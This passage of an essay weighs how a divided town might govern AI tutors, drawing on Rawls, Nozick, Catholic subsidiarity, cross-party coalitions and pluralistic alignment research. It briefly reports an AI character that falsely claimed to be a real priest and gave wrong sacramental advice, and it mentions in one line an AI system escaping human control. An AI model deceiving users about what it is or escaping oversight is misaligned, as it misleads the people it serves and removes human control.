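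Some critics think supposedly neutral rules rest on an unstated view of the person. Michael Sandel argued in *Liberalism and the Limits of Justice* (1982) that Rawls imagined people as choosers who stand apart from their own aims, whereas real people are already bound to parents, a country or a God. A board that lets every family decide treats a child's upbringing as a choice, even though some of the town's parents see it as a duty they were born to.

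Rawls answered that he was describing people only as citizens. A Baptist can believe that God chose her and still want the state to treat her faith as her own affair. This defends the theory well, but it doesn't make a rule's effects any more equal. Gerald Gaus, in *Reasonable pluralism and the domain of the political*, adds that free people disagree reasonably about most of politics as well as religion. He thinks Rawls's consensus is so thin that citizens end up appealing to their own worldviews when they use state power against each other.

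Gaus is right about a case like the tutors, since the town could agree that all citizens are free and equal and still disagree about what to do. But the board can compare the burdens of each option even when none is neutral. Requiring the tutor to identify itself as a machine doesn't burden the nurse, while under a ban her son could lose a year of mathematics.

Careful wording can also make a rule acceptable to people with opposite beliefs. The declaration says both that AI must not get legal personhood and that companies should not design systems that would deserve it. Someone who thinks no machine could ever feel anything gives up nothing by accepting the second part, and someone who fears that machines might suffer has a strong reason to want it. The wording still excludes optimists who look forward to digital minds, and no wording could include them without losing most of the other supporters.

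### Coalitions that agree on what to stop

The signatories have found it harder to agree on what to do. When Bernie Sanders and Bannon appeared at the Pro-Human Assembly in September, Sanders wanted President Trump to negotiate a treaty with China to pause the development of advanced AI. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) reports that Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and technology first. The two plans conflict because China is unlikely to sign a treaty with a country that is trying to cut it off.

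A smaller alliance had already broken up. Humans First began as a cross-party group and met in a New York church hall in March. A month later it became an organisation of "grassroots conservatives" under Amy Kremer, an ally of Trump. In the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), Kremer says the left and right work in completely different ways and "our lexicon is different". Some of Trump's allies suspect the group is a front for donors from the effective altruism movement, which funded an earlier stage of the project. Kremer denies taking their money.

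However, people can block something together without agreeing on what to do instead. Republican and Democratic senators joined to remove the moratorium on state AI laws, but a year later they could not agree on a joint bill. Similarly, the teachers' union and the Baptist couple in the town might defeat the tutor together, then discover that the union wants to spend the money on more teachers while the couple want help with fees at a Christian school.

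The American Federation of Teachers could have campaigned for child safety on its own, but its leader, Randi Weingarten, expects lawmakers to pay more attention if unions and churches make the same demand. Such an alliance could last longer if its members support one rule at a time than if they try to agree on the future.

Some of the people involved want to build AI as well as object to it. The Pro-Human AI Coalition, whose founders include Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, has more than 50 member organisations. It plans to design a "pro-human AI stack", an architecture for systems that are safe, open and fair. Its members will have to decide what such a system should tell a teenager who asks about abortion, which the declaration's signatories could avoid doing.

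### Letting each community decide

If people cannot agree on one answer, they might agree to let different places have different ones. The Catholic principle of subsidiarity, which Pope Leo applies to AI, supports this approach. Pope Pius XI wrote in *Quadragesimo Anno* (1931) that it is unjust for a larger and higher body to take over what smaller ones can do for themselves. By this principle, the town rather than the national government should decide about its own schools, and perhaps each school should decide for itself. Families would keep control of what happens at home.

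The word "subsidiarity" comes from the Latin for "help", and the principle gives the larger body a duty to help the smaller one do what it cannot do alone. A town can't afford a trial with a thousand pupils to find out whether an AI tutor weakens their arithmetic. A state government could pay for the trial, publish the results, and let the town decide what to do.

Robert Nozick, a colleague of Rawls at Harvard, reached a similar conclusion from a belief in individual rights. He lists people as different as Ludwig Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor and the baseball player Yogi Berra in the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), and doubts that any one kind of society would be best for all of them. He instead proposes a minimal state that would protect people from force, theft and fraud, and let them form whatever communities they liked and leave any they disliked. The Internet Encyclopedia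 of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick* describes the result as a constellation of communities.

These communities could be much stricter than the state. A village could forbid its members to use AI at all, if they had agreed to this and were free to leave. Nozick thought it "enormously unlikely" that anyone could plan the ideal society in advance, according to the Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023). He preferred to let people try many arrangements and abandon the bad ones. If one town adopts AI tutors and the next does not, parents in both can compare the results after ten years.

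Children are a problem for Nozick because they have not agreed to anything. He wrote that they must somehow be "informed of the range of alternatives in the world", but as Natural Rights Libertarian's *Nozick’s Utopia and the Problem of Children* points out, he did not say how. A girl from the village without AI might be unable to find work anywhere else. The state could require the village to teach her to use AI before she turns 18, but its elders might say that this destroys the way of life they came to protect. In Natural Rights Libertarian's *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?*, the political theorist Chandran Kukathas objects more generally that a state that guards people's right to leave must make contested decisions about what that right requires.

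### The right to refuse

A community can also protect its minorities by letting them opt out. American parents with religious objections already have some protection. In 2025 the Supreme Court sided with Muslim and Christian parents in Maryland who wanted to take their children out of lessons that used storybooks with gay and transgender characters. The Baptist couple might be able to use that ruling against the tutor if they could show that the tutor interfered with their daughter's religious upbringing. But the ruling rests on religious freedom, so an atheist who had read Oakeshott and worried about his son's habits would have no such claim. A general right to opt out would protect him as well as the couple.

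In medicine, patients can usually refuse a treatment, and European law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions made entirely by a machine. But how much these rights help depends on the alternatives still available. A woman who refuses to let AI read her scan still needs a doctor who can read it, and if the hospital now employs half as many radiologists, she may wait for months.

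Refusing AI is easiest in worship. No American government could make a church use AI, and a congregation that wants its pastor to write his own sermons can tell him so. A member who disagrees with her congregation can join another church, though she may lose most of her friends.

Alternatives can cost more per person as fewer people use them. Suppose the school keeps its homework club for pupils who refuse the tutor, and pays one adult $40 to run it for an hour on each of 180 school days. The club costs $7,200 a year, which is $480 per pupil if 15 attend and $2,400 if three do. At $2,400, taxpayers may begin to ask why three families should get so much. The right to refuse is therefore most at risk when few others share the objection, which is also when people most need it.

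### When a town cannot decide alone

Even if a whole town keeps AI out of its schools, its pupils may lose university places to applicants from elsewhere with more polished coursework. The Amish can refuse many technologies partly because their children rarely compete for those places. Most families who opt out alone would be at a disadvantage, like someone who leaves TikTok while everyone else stays.

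Subsidiarity requires the larger body to help the smaller one, so it offers a remedy that Nozick's minimal state does not. A state could require its universities to select applicants by supervised exams taken without AI. The town could then teach without AI, and its neighbours could use AI tutors that really taught their pupils something. The exams would burden students who work better with AI, but they would leave both towns with a real choice. They would help the town's pupils less when those pupils later applied to firms that expect everyone to use AI.

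Other effects of AI cross borders no matter what a town decides. A pupil whose school has no AI can still use a chatbot on a phone, and a company hundreds of miles away decides how that chatbot responds. If one county allowed parents to edit embryos, their children could grow up to marry people from a county that did not. A system that escaped human control would also endanger towns that had voted against it.

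Different decisions belong at different levels, as the essay in *The American Mind* argued about state and national rules. People will still disagree about which level is right for each one. AI companies would like Congress to overrule the states in the name of a national market, and a senator who dislikes chatbots could describe almost any harm to children as a national emergency. It seems fair to ask anyone who wants a decision made at a higher level to show that the harm or the competition crosses borders.

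### AI that reflects more than one tradition

If every town uses models from the same few companies, local choice may depend on whether those models can differ from place to place. Researchers call the goal of making models reflect people's different values pluralistic alignment. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways a model could do this.

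Suppose a pupil asks the tutor whether it is wrong to eat animals. The tutor could describe the range of reasonable answers. It could answer from within a tradition her family had chosen, such as Hinduism. Or it could match the population: if 70 percent of people think eating meat is acceptable, it would give that answer about 70 percent of the time. The last method is useful for simulating a survey, but a child who asks once would in effect get a random stranger's opinion.

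Sorensen and colleagues also found signs that the usual alignment methods make models match the spread of human opinion less well. Shibani Santurkar and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models reflected the views of some groups particularly poorly, including people over 65 and frequent attenders of religious services. A town with many churches therefore has some reason to distrust an AI tutor that its makers call neutral.

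AI companies can ask the public what rules their models should follow. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. The researchers used the most widely supported rules to train a model, which was as capable as one trained on Anthropic's own rules and showed less bias against various social groups. But they had to leave out statements that divided people, such as whether an AI should put the common good before individual liberty, so the method doesn't settle the questions people disagree about.

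AI can also help people look for a compromise. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported training a model to draft statements that a divided group could accept. British participants preferred its drafts to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and groups that used it ended up less divided. The school board could try this with parents. The couple might object to letting AI settle an argument about AI. Neighbours who work out a compromise themselves also get practice at living together.

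Religious leaders have been advising AI companies for some years. Microsoft and IBM signed the Vatican's Rome Call for AI Ethics in 2020, and leaders of several Asian religions signed it in Hiroshima in 2024. Its principles, such as transparency and inclusion, are so general that a company can sign them without changing its products. More recent meetings have dealt with how models behave. According to the *Washington Post*, Anthropic invited about 15 Christian leaders to its headquarters in March 2026 to discuss Claude's moral development, including how it should treat people who are grieving.

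Such meetings may improve the models, since a priest who has sat with hundreds of widows knows things about grief that engineers may not. But although the company is listening to others, it chooses its guests and can ignore their advice, so the meetings leave largely unanswered Pope Leo's complaint about a few people choosing everyone's values.

Some believers would rather have models built for their own faith. Magisterium AI, which a Catholic technology company launched in 2023, answers questions from church documents and cites them. A model built for one faith may still misrepresent it. In 2024 the American group Catholic Answers introduced Father Justin, an AI character that claimed to be a real priest and told a user that it was acceptable to baptise a baby in Gatorade. Within days the group removed the character's title and clerical collar.

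A Catholic school could choose an AI tutor built on Catholic sources. An American public school could not teach one religion as true, but it might let each family choose how the tutor discusses moral questions. The school board would need to limit this choice, because a family might also want the tutor to deny evolution. Rawls's standard for public argument includes the settled conclusions of science, so a workable rule might be that families can choose the tutor's moral perspective but not what it teaches about biology. The tutor should also explain what other people believe, or children will grow up hearing only their parents' views from it.

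All this may satisfy parents who worry about what the tutor says, but the Baptist couple worried about what their daughter would stop doing. Even a tutor that quoted Proverbs would replace the people they wanted her to learn patience from. To meet their objection, the board would have to limit how much she used the tutor. The board could choose a tutor that gives hints instead of answers, allow it for half an hour a day, keep the homework club open to everyone, and vote again after two years. The nurse's son would get help with fractions, though less than the company had offered. The couple's daughter could go to the club, where she might have to wait while the teacher helped someone else.
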